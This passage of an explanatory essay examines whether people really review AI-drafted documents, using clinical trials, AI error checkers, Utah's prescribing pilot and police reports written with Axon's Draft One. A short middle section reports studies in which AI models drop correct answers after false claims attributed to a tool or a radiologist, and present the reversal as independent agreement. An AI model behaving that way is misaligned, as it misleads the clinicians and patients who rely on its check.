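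That last figure comes from only three attempts at the six cases, using instructions that the researchers had refined, while the doctors had to write their own. Still, the doctors with GPT-4 apparently missed most of the benefit it could have given them. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial did not measure why. The doctors may have asked poor questions, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions.

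*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) used the same cases to test a version of GPT-4 set up for collaboration. Some of the 70 clinicians saw the AI's analysis before answering, and they averaged 85%. The rest averaged 75% answering alone, then 82% after they saw the analysis and could revise their answers. The AI alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different from either group's final average. An earlier version, *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), reports that the AI's score is based on 30 responses, five for each case.

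So a better way of working together closed most of the gap, but there is still no evidence that the clinicians made the AI more accurate. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, describe a similar result for treatment decisions. Doctors with GPT-4 scored higher than doctors without it, but they took longer and did not outperform GPT-4 alone.

A 2026 article in the medical journal JAMA by Emanuel and three colleagues argues that a doctor's supervision may sometimes make care less accurate. According to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), they cite an analysis of 106 experiments in which working together helped when the person was better than the machine and did harm when the machine was better. One of the four heads an AI clinic company, and another is an investor in it. If they are right, a required signature costs money and may also let a doctor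 replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

These trials provide only limited evidence about signatures. The doctors were solving cases rather than checking drafts. Clinicians had also prepared the case summaries, so the AI received the history, examination findings and test results already organized. A test like this can't show whether anyone listened to the patient's lungs, which a signed note is supposed to establish. Goh and colleagues warn against treating their result as support for AI diagnosis without a doctor's oversight.

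Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested an AI that checked clinicians' work in a trial of 9,691 patients at 16 clinics in Kenya. For about half the patients, the AI read the record as the clinician wrote it and raised a red alert if something looked wrong or harmful. It cost about four cents per patient. Clinicians with the AI wrote better notes, but treatment failed about equally often, for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the AI and 2.0% of patients whose clinicians did not.

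One reason may be that clinicians often disregarded the alerts. Experts reviewed 1,000 of them and judged the AI's advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of cases. Clinicians followed all of the advice in 19.5% of cases and none of it in 23.2%, and the experts thought the clinicians' response was unjustified 72% of the time. These findings support giving the AI more authority, but the experts also considered 42 of the 1,000 pieces of advice at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, and an AI that could act alone would have acted on those too.

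### Fewer errors, weaker review

Suppose an AI scribe makes an error in 5% of 10,000 notes, and the doctors who review them miss 40% of the errors. A better scribe makes an error in 1% of notes, but the doctors now see errors so rarely that they miss 80%.

| | Older scribe | Better scribe |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an error | 500 | 100 |
| Errors the doctors catch | 300 | 20 |
| Errors the doctors sign | 200 | 80 |
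| Review time per error caught, at one minute per note | 33 minutes | 8 hours 20 minutes |

As in the earlier example of better software, patients are safer even though the review is worse. With no review, the second scribe would still leave only 100 errors, half as many as before. A hospital could reasonably ask whether its doctors should spend those 167 hours on something else.

These averages assume that the software keeps working as usual. Suppose an update makes the better scribe leave the allergy out of 3% of notes. That adds 300 errors. Doctors who miss 80% of errors will sign 240 of these and catch 60, so corrections rise from 20 to 80. A hospital that counts corrections could spot the fault quickly. Probably nobody will spot it if doctors fix the notes without recording the corrections, and if the hospital has abolished review, there are no corrections to count.

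Even a weak review can therefore alert people to a common fault, but it offers little protection against a single unusual error, such as a misplaced decimal point in the dose of a rare drug. Pharmacy software that blocks any dose above a set maximum would catch that error however tired the doctor is, but such limits protect only against dangers that somebody anticipated.

### AI as a proofreader

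An AI can read every document, and it doesn't get bored. *Artificial Authority*, a review of AI judges in healthcare, describes one that scored summaries of patients' records much as clinicians did. It took 22 seconds per summary, compared with about ten minutes for a physician.

Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, tested the AI model DeepSeek-R1 on 100 Chinese emergency reports, half of which contained planted errors. The model found 61% of the 64 errors with plain instructions and 84% when the instructions included six example reports. Among the radiologists compared with the model in the six-example test, two trainees found about half of the errors, and two senior radiologists found 84% and 94%.

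The researchers then ran the model on 800 real reports awaiting their final check. It flagged 207, and senior radiologists confirmed an error in 117 of those (57%). The test doesn't show how many errors the model missed, but checking the flagged reports looks like a good use of a radiologist's time.

The model read only the text, though. It could detect that a report described the left little finger in one section and the right in another, but not that the radiologist had overlooked a fracture on the scan. With the examples, it found all 12 planted omissions, but these were gaps visible in the report itself, such as a finding that the conclusion didn't mention.

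A fact missing from a clinic note is harder to catch because it may leave no trace in the note. Fox's team, which audited the three commercial scribes, tested AI judges on this problem in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. The researchers made faulty copies of complete notes by removing, adding or changing a fact, and the judges scored each note against the transcript. Eight versions of the judge ranked the faulty copy below the complete note 79% to 94% of the time when a fact had been added or changed, but only 50% to 63% of the time when one had been removed. Random guessing would get 50%. A judge that Composo, Fox's employer, uses in its own work got 52% on omissions.

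Telling an AI judge to look for missing information mostly made it flag more notes, whether or not they were complete. One version flagged 40% of the notes with an omission and 32% of the complete ones. Asking it eight times or rewording the instructions didn't solve the problem. The researchers had more success when the AI first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The more sensitive of their two methods flagged 37% of notes with an omission and 6% of complete notes.

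That is an improvement, but not enough to replace a reader. Physicians in the Davis trial found something missing in 18% of their drafts. In 1,000 such notes, a checker with those rates would catch about 66 of the 180 with an omission, miss the other 114, and wrongly flag about 51 complete notes. It might do worse in practice, since the team had to recalibrate its method for real scribes' notes.

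The fact list also has to come from the right source. An AI could have caught the missing process validation at Purolea only by starting from the FDA's rules rather than the factory's own records.

### Reassuring claims

Software often gives an AI checker the results of other tools, and the checker may accept them too easily. Liu and Gao asked 11 AI models or model versions to look for security holes in computer code. Each piece of code came with notes from an analysis tool, and the researchers had falsified some of the notes. False notes that the code contained a necessary safety check reduced the share of real holes the models found by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same code. False notes that a check was missing never significantly reduced accuracy, because the models tended to look for the check and find it.

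The models could often have recognized that the assurances were false. When the researchers told one model to verify each claim separately, it refuted 76% of the false assurances. Showing it those refutations before the audit raised its accuracy by 12 points. A second model gained less, and that gain could have been due to chance.

This is a bad sign for regulated work, where documents consist largely of assurances such as "no exceptions noted." These models tended to accept that kind of claim, and an AI auditor would most need to catch the false ones.

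An AI may be even more easily swayed by a claim attributed to a person than by a tool's output. Roy and colleagues gave four Claude models 20 yes-or-no questions about medical images, then presented a false finding after each answer. When the finding came from a software tool, the weakest model abandoned its correct answer in 15 of 18 cases, and the strongest in 1 of 13. When the same finding came as a sentence attributed to a radiologist, the strongest model abandoned its correct answer in 10 of 13. The study is very small, and the finding reached the model in a different way in each case, so the radiologist's authority may not explain the difference.

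The models' explanations hid most of these reversals. In one case, the strongest model first described the diaphragm's curve as normal. After the false claim, it wrote that the curve was gone, "in agreement with the reviewing radiologist". Anyone who read only the second answer would take it for independent confirmation.

Everett and colleagues saw something similar in a sample of their cases. They had told the AI to analyse each case independently before considering the clinician's answers. But when the clinician answered first, all three of the clinician's diagnoses appeared in the AI's analysis 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. An AI that checks a signed note may therefore go along with the doctor, who may already have gone along with the AI that drafted it.

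### Two models, one mistake

Two AI checkers give less protection if they tend to miss the same errors, as do an engineer and an AI searching for the same hazards.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared answers from more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had made them, so two excellent models may be less useful as checks on each other than their individual scores suggest.

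Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

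9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2.

Adding more models of the same kind could not raise the total above 1 ÷ 0.39, or about 2.6. When all nine models agreed, they were right 91% of the time, while nine independent judges of the same ability would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. Kohli deliberately included sentences that people disagree about, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings.

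Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a lower average correlation of 0.21 among ten AI judges, which makes the ten worth about 3.5 independent judges. Using a different type of AI may not help much either, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that two kinds of judge made some of the same errors despite being built differently.

The table applies these correlations to two checkers that each miss 20% of errors.

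| Correlation between their misses | Errors that get past both, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 (unrelated) | 40 |
| 0.21 | 74 |
| 0.39 | 102 |
| 1 (identical) | 200 |

A person can be a better second checker than another AI, even if the person misses more errors. A person who misses 40% of errors, independently of the first AI, would let through 80 of the 1,000. A second AI that misses only 20%, but whose misses have a correlation of 0.39 with the first AI's, would let through 102. The person loses this advantage if they see the AI's verdict first and go along with it.

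New information can help more than either. If a recording is inaudible when the patient answers a question about allergies, every model that reads the transcript lacks the answer, and they may all make the same guess. The answer is still available from the pharmacy's records or the patient.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah has openly chosen to reduce human review. As Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (October 2026), the state is letting an AI from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician reviews the AI's decisions afterward. After that, a physician checks only a weekly sample. Utah already allowed another company's AI to renew nearly 200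 common medications.

This provides less oversight than having a doctor approve every prescription, but it isn't review theater as long as nobody presents the later prescriptions as a doctor's decisions.

The early stages can reveal common problems but not rare ones. If the AI makes a serious mistake with one patient in 100, there is a 37% chance that none of the first 100 patients will be affected. Even after 500 patients without a serious mistake, the true rate could still be about six in 1,000. The results also apply only to the version of the software tested, so a major update would be a good reason to restart the count.

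Weekly samples have a similar limit. Suppose the AI issues 1,000 prescriptions a week and a physician checks 50. Any single bad prescription has a 5% chance of being in the sample. A fault that affects 2% of prescriptions has a 95% chance of appearing in the sample within three weeks, but the physician still has to recognise it. In those three weeks, about 60 patients will have received a faulty prescription, which may be tolerable for acne cream but would not be for insulin.

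It is less clear who answers for the AI's mistakes. In the first stage, an injured patient can point to the physician who approved the prescription. In the second, the physician may find the mistake only after the patient has started the treatment. In the third, no physician will ever see most patients' cases. epocrates notes that regulation and liability still assume a supervising human.

The company is the most sensible party to hold liable, because it profits from the prescriptions and can correct a fault for every patient at once. But a patient might still have to prove that the software was at fault, and the company could reply that the patient described the rash badly or that the state had approved the arrangement. The pilot is only two months old, and no court seems to have decided such a case. A rule that made the company liable for every prescription, with insurance to cover claims,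 would settle most of these disputes in advance. It would also give the company a reason to check more prescriptions than the required weekly sample.

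## How can anyone tell whether a review took place, and what makes reviews better?

The most direct way to find out whether people review documents is to plant errors in some of them and count how many the reviewers find. Airports have tested baggage screeners this way for years, but few organisations seem to do it with documents. Indirect signs, such as how quickly someone signed, are easier to check, but all of them can mislead. In experiments, some changes to how people review have made them less likely to accept wrong AI answers, but there is little evidence from ordinary jobs.

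### Signs in the log

Adults read roughly 240 words a minute, so a 600-word clinic note takes two and a half minutes. A doctor who signs the note eight seconds after opening it had time to read only about 30 words. Cigna's average of 1.2 seconds per denial was damaging for the same reason. A longer time is much weaker evidence that the doctor read the note, because they may have been on the phone while it was on the screen. Even a short time can mislead if the doctor had already read the draft in a window that the log doesn't cover. And if the clinic requires two minutes per note, a doctor can open ten notes, see a patient, and then sign all ten without reading them.

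The share of text that a reviewer changes is no more reliable, as the medical records showed. It is also easy to manipulate, since a reviewer who must change 10% of every draft can replace words with synonyms, such as "started" with "began", until they reach that target. If the draft is already correct, they have to alter correct text, which may introduce errors.

A reviewer who has approved 300 drafts in a row looks careless. If each draft had a 2% chance of deserving rejection, the chance that all 300 were fine is about one in 430. But an organisation seldom knows the true rate. It could instead assign drafts at random, so that everyone gets a similar mix, and compare reviewers. This works until people learn that rejecting 2% is normal. A reviewer can then reject six of the 300 at random, which matches the normal rate but stops only about 2% of the bad drafts.

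Much of the evidence against Delve was identical wording across documents. But hospitals and auditors have good reasons to use standard text, and a language model can easily reword each copy.

These signs are still worth collecting. A thousand sign-offs completed in eight seconds each would give an inspector a very good reason to ask questions. But the signs are much better at showing that a review didn't happen than that it did, and they become less reliable once people's pay or jobs depend on them.

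### Testing reviewers with planted errors

Many airport X-ray machines can insert a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife into the picture of a passenger's bag. If the screener presses the button for a suspicious item, the machine reveals that the threat was fake, and the screener checks the bag again without the image. Otherwise the machine records a miss. In the European Union, screeners whose scores fall below a threshold must get more training.

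In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed nearly 1.2 million of these fake threats, which 728 screeners at one European airport saw over four years. The airport had also sent people through security with real prohibited items. The screeners found 79% of the real items, a smaller share than they found of the fakes, but those who found more fakes also found more real items. So the scores are useful for comparing screeners, but a screener who finds 90% of the fakes probably finds fewer than 90% of real threats.

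Planted errors are also meant to counteract the prevalence effect described earlier. A screener might never see a real bomb, but the airport put a fake threat in 2.9% of bags.

The same test on documents gives a catch rate. If a doctor finds 12 of 20 seeded errors, the estimated catch rate is 60%, but with so few errors the 95% interval runs from about 39% to 78%. The doctor might miss most errors or catch more than three quarters of them. If the doctor finds 60 of 100, the interval narrows to about 50% to 69%.

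Buser and colleagues give a similar figure for comparing people. After about 100 fake threats per screener, the scores had a *reliability* of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners and the rest was chance. They recommend at least 0.8 before a score has consequences for someone, and ideally more than 0.9. A standard formula predicts how reliability grows when a test becomes *k* times as long:

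new reliability = *k* × old reliability ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × old reliability).

Raising a test's reliability from 0.7 to 0.9 requires making it nearly four times as long. In the first six months of the data, that meant 357 fake threats instead of 93. By the last six months, most screeners were finding nearly all the fakes, and their scores had become too similar to tell the screeners apart. Reaching 0.9 would then have taken 728 fakes, more than any screener saw.

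If 2.9% of notes contain a seeded error, a doctor who signs 20 notes a day would need about 170 working days to see 100 such errors. Thirty such doctors would together see 100 in six days. A clinic could therefore learn quickly how well its doctors review as a group, but should be slow to discipline any one of them.

A doctor who isn't reading at all is easier to identify. A doctor who catches a third of errors, like the physicians in Biro's simulation, would miss ten in a row less than 2% of the time, so ten straight misses are strong evidence that a doctor is reading very badly or not at all.

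Planted errors have to resemble real ones, and Buser and colleagues cite research in which screeners thought about a third of the fake threats looked unrealistic. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger warn in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that artificial-looking images may undermine the technique. Scores at the airport Buser and colleagues studied rose over the four years, but the data couldn't show whether screeners had improved or had learned to recognise the fakes. A reviewer can also score well by querying everything, so a fair test has to count false alarms, which the airport data did not include.

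Another danger is that a screener who reports something suspicious and learns that it isn't one of the planted fakes may wrongly assume the bag is safe. A doctor who queries an odd dose and learns that nobody planted it might make the same mistake.

Planting errors in patients' records needs extra care too. Software that plants a wrong dose has a record of where it is and can restore the correct one before anyone else sees the note. That isn't enough if the doctor has already changed the treatment plan to fit the wrong dose.

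### Estimating what two reviewers both missed

Two reviewers can estimate how many errors remain without planting any, with a method ecologists use to count fish. Suppose Ana and Ben check the same long report separately. Ana finds 30 errors, Ben finds 24, and 18 are on both lists.

Ben found 18 of the 30 errors that Ana found, or 60%. If he is equally good at finding the rest, the 24 errors he found are 60% of the total, so the report contains 24 ÷ 0.60 = 40. Together they found 30 + 24 − 18 = 36, which leaves about four that both missed.

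This estimate assumes that one person's chance of finding an error doesn't depend on whether the other person found it. In practice, both people tend to find the easy errors and miss the hard ones. If the report also lacks 20 facts that neither Ana nor Ben would think to look for, their lists stay the same and the estimate stays at four, although the true number is 24.

The estimate is less accurate if the reviewers talk to each other. If Ana tells Ben enough of her findings that all 24 errors he reports are also on her list, the formula gives a total of 30, and no errors seem to remain unfound. The same can happen if both rely on passages that an AI has highlighted, or if the reviewers are two AI models with similar weaknesses. If Ana and Ben instead divide the work, so that she mostly checks the doses and he mostly checks the dates, they will find few of the same errors and the estimate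 will be far too high.

The estimate is also unreliable when the reviewers find few errors. If Ana finds five errors and Ben finds four, the estimated total is 10 if they have two errors in common and 20 if they have only one. The method also doubles the work of review, so it is best suited to long or important documents, where even a low estimate of the remaining errors can be a reason to keep looking.

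### Squirrels in police reports

Axon, which makes many of the body cameras that US police wear, sells software called Draft One. It drafts a report from the audio of an officer's camera, and the officer edits and signs it. The report is often the only written record of an incident, and it can affect whether prosecutors charge someone.

Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes several safeguards. If the audio lacks a detail, the draft contains a bracketed gap, which must be gone before the officer can submit the report. The officer must also type their name under a statement that they have reviewed the report "in detail" and are willing to testify to its accuracy. An officer can copy up to half of the draft into another system, in short pieces, before having to sign.

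Police departments can also set the software to insert absurd errors, which the officer must remove before submitting the report. In one of Axon's examples, an international spy network turns out to be "a group of highly trained squirrels".

This is an easy seeded-error test, because an officer can spot the squirrels by skimming, without remembering anything about the incident. Removing them shows that someone looked at the text, not that they compared it with what happened. The software blocks the report until the errors are gone, so an officer who misses one can try again. The audit trail that Axon describes doesn't include a score.

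The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* similarly suggests that the planted errors may be too unlike real ones to help much, though this needs testing. But real errors are occasionally just as silly. In Utah, software that picked up a film playing in the background reportedly wrote that the officer had turned into a frog.

The memo also describes experiments at Carnegie Mellon University with errors that were harder to spot. Experienced officers edited reports that contained invented facts, omissions and events in the wrong order, but they missed many of the problems, including a false statement that a suspect was holding a knife. These officers had no training in editing AI text and knew it was a research exercise, so they might do better at work.

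Another optional setting in Draft One requires officers to change at least 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the words. Departments can also set it to warn officers without stopping them. Deleted and moved words both count as changes. In a 400-word draft with the 10% setting, moving two 20-word sentences to another paragraph would be enough.

Departments seem to have had little interest in the planted errors, at least at first. Stanley (2024), in *Police Departments Shouldn’t Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports*, quotes Axon's chief executive as saying "most agencies are saying no, they wouldn't use it". Draft One is off by default for felonies and arrests, but Axon executives said most departments then using it had turned it on for all incidents. The journalist Tekendra Parmar found that departments had switched off tools that show which reports AI wrote, according to Marketplace's *Police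 departments are quietly disabling safeguards for AI-generated reports* (2025).

Nobody seems to have published a more recent count of departments that use the planted errors. Outsiders can't easily compile one, because each department chooses its own settings and some refuse to release them.

For a long time it was also hard to see what officers had changed in the AI's draft. The digital-rights group EFF (2025) found that the draft disappeared once the officer closed the window. An Axon manager said this was deliberate, because keeping drafts would create "disclosure headaches" for customers. EFF also reports that a bug let officers get around the safeguards at least three times.

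Since December 2025, departments have been able to keep the AI's original draft, using a feature that Axon added to support new laws and that is off by default. If a department turns it on, a defence lawyer who obtains the draft could compare it with the final report and see every change. The comparison would not show whether the officer checked the sentences that stayed the same. Axon (2025) describes making such comparisons itself to find out how accurate its drafts are.

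Supervisors are supposed to provide another check. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, describes a study in which 92 senior officers rated 80 reports, 20 of which officers had written with Draft One. The senior officers had approved reports for an average of 22 years, but they did no better than a coin flip at guessing which reports involved AI. Supervisors therefore can't single out AI-assisted reports for extra attention unless somebody labels them.

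Raters judged the AI-assisted reports less accurate, by enough to move a typical report from the 50th to the 36th percentile. But they rated five qualities, and only accuracy is reported to differ significantly. If AI made no difference to any of the five, and the ratings were independent, at least one would still differ this much about 18% of the time. So I would treat the result as a warning rather than a firm finding.

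### Deciding before seeing the draft

An organisation can ask people to reach their own answer before the software shows them the AI's. Liu and Gao summarise earlier research in which this reduced over-reliance. In an experiment with 199 people, Zana Buçinca and two colleagues (2021) found that such designs reduced over-reliance more than explaining the AI's answer did. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most, which is a problem for a company that wants its staff to use the software.

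Making people less reliant on AI doesn't always make them more accurate, because they may also reject good advice. In the diagnosis trial by Everett and colleagues, clinicians who answered before seeing the AI's analysis ended up scoring slightly lower on average than those who saw it first.

For a clinic note, the doctor could write down the diagnosis, drugs and allergies before opening the AI's draft. This might take a minute and would give the doctor something to compare with the draft. I expect it would help most with catching omissions. But the evidence for this approach comes from experiments on decisions, and nobody seems to have tested it on notes that doctors sign.

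A related idea is to show people the case for more than one answer. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people difficult questions and an AI model that was right 75% of the time. Half of them first read the AI's arguments for both possible answers. This made them more accurate when the AI was wrong, but not overall.

This kind of trade-off gets worse as AI improves. If the AI is wrong a quarter of the time, a gain of three points on its wrong answers makes up for a loss of one point on its right ones. If it is wrong 5% of the time, the gain has to be 19 points. The trade-off might still be worthwhile when a wrong answer can kill someone and unnecessary doubt only leads to a phone call.

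In a second experiment, Recchia and colleagues let people research the AI's answers online. Participants became more confident in the answers, even when the answers were wrong. They may have looked mainly for evidence that the answers were right, or found relevant pages that didn't settle the question. A reviewer can therefore spend time checking an answer without finding its errors.

### Links to the source

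Software can also show where each statement in a draft came from. *Evidence-Linked Radiology Reporting* (2026) proposes drafts that show whether a phrase comes from a measurement, an earlier report, the radiologist's dictation or an AI model, and that flag unsupported claims. Draft One already lets officers see the transcript alongside the draft.

Links, like explanations, should help most when checking them is much quicker than redoing the work, and Liu and Gao mention research that supports this. A doctor can check "500 mg" in a few seconds by clicking on it and hearing the patient say it. But people can still misjudge a source, as the physicians in Chanda's experiment did. *Evidence-Linked Radiology Reporting* describes a design, and no trial seems to have measured how that design affects what radiologists catch.

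Links also don't help doctors notice a fact that the draft leaves out, because there is no statement to click on. And if a hospital counts clicks as proof of review, doctors can click without listening.

### Reading a few documents properly

A reviewer who is short of time could read some documents thoroughly instead of skimming them all. Suppose a clinic has 1,000 notes, 50 of which contain an error, and its doctors have 1,000 minutes to review them. The catch rates below are invented.

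| How the doctors spend the time | Catch rate | Errors corrected |
|---|---|---|
| One minute on each of the 1,000 notes | 20% | 10 |
| Ten minutes on each of 100 notes, chosen at random | 80% | 4 |
| Ten minutes on each of the 100 riskiest notes, which contain half of the errors | 80% | 20 |

With these numbers, reading a random sample corrects fewer errors than skimming. But the clinic learns from the sample that at least about 4% of its notes are faulty and what the faults are, and it can use this to fix the software. Reading the riskiest notes corrects the most errors, if the clinic can identify them. It could start with notes that contain new prescriptions or come from unclear recordings. In both cases, the clinic must not let the other 900 notes go out as though a doctor had checked them.

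Some police departments have tried audits like this. The City of Boulder tells residents that its safeguards ensure an officer reviews and approves every Draft One report, "ensuring accuracy", but a signature can't ensure accuracy. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Boulder's police also tried a monthly audit that compared AI-assisted reports with the video. This is a much better check because the video can reveal errors in a signed report. Oklahoma City's police tried comparing AI-assisted reports with reports officers had written themselves. Police have therefore used sampling, but there seems to be no published trial that compares it with a quick look at everything.

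### When there isn't enough time

All of these methods take time, and AI can leave reviewers with less of it by producing more to review. Tate and Yang's *‘Like drinking from a firehose’* draws on an industry panel in New Zealand and conversations with organisations. It reports that people with little knowledge of a subject can now produce a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, which an expert then spends hours correcting. Tate and Yang estimate that the writer used to do about 80% of the work and the reviewer 20%, and that AI has reversed these shares.

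If a proper review takes four hours, one person producing a report every half hour creates enough work for eight full-time reviewers. With only one reviewer, each 50-page report gets half an hour, or 36 seconds a page. Tate and Yang report that reviewers sometimes "let it go" because they can't keep up.

Under that pressure, a reviewer will probably stop writing down their own answer first and stop following the links, because the document can go out without either. Seeded errors would at least reveal the decline, if a manager is willing to look at the results. Checking a fixed sample is easier to keep up, since the sample doesn't have to grow with the number of documents.

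Tate and Yang also found burnout and high turnover among the experts. If junior staff who trust the AI more replace them, approvals may speed up while reviews get worse, and a manager who tracks only speed would see an improvement. Their account is based on conversations rather than measurements, so it can't show how common this is. But one senior manager told them the company aimed to cut its engineering team to a quarter of its size within 18 months, which suggests it may not be setting aside much time for review.

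The obvious remedy is to schedule time for review and limit how many documents each person approves. Airports already limit how long screeners spend on X-ray images. At the airport that Buser's team studied, screeners usually changed position about every 20 minutes. Even that may be too long on a busy day. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for security screening, cites a study in which detection fell after ten minutes when the workload was high.

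For documents, protected review time is a sensible idea that remains mostly untested in trials. It would also use up much of the time AI saves. Police in Anchorage, Alaska, found that the time officers spent reviewing Draft One reports cut into the time the software saved, according to EFF, which is a sign that the officers were reading the drafts. If an organisation won't pay for review time, it would be more honest to label the documents as unreviewed.
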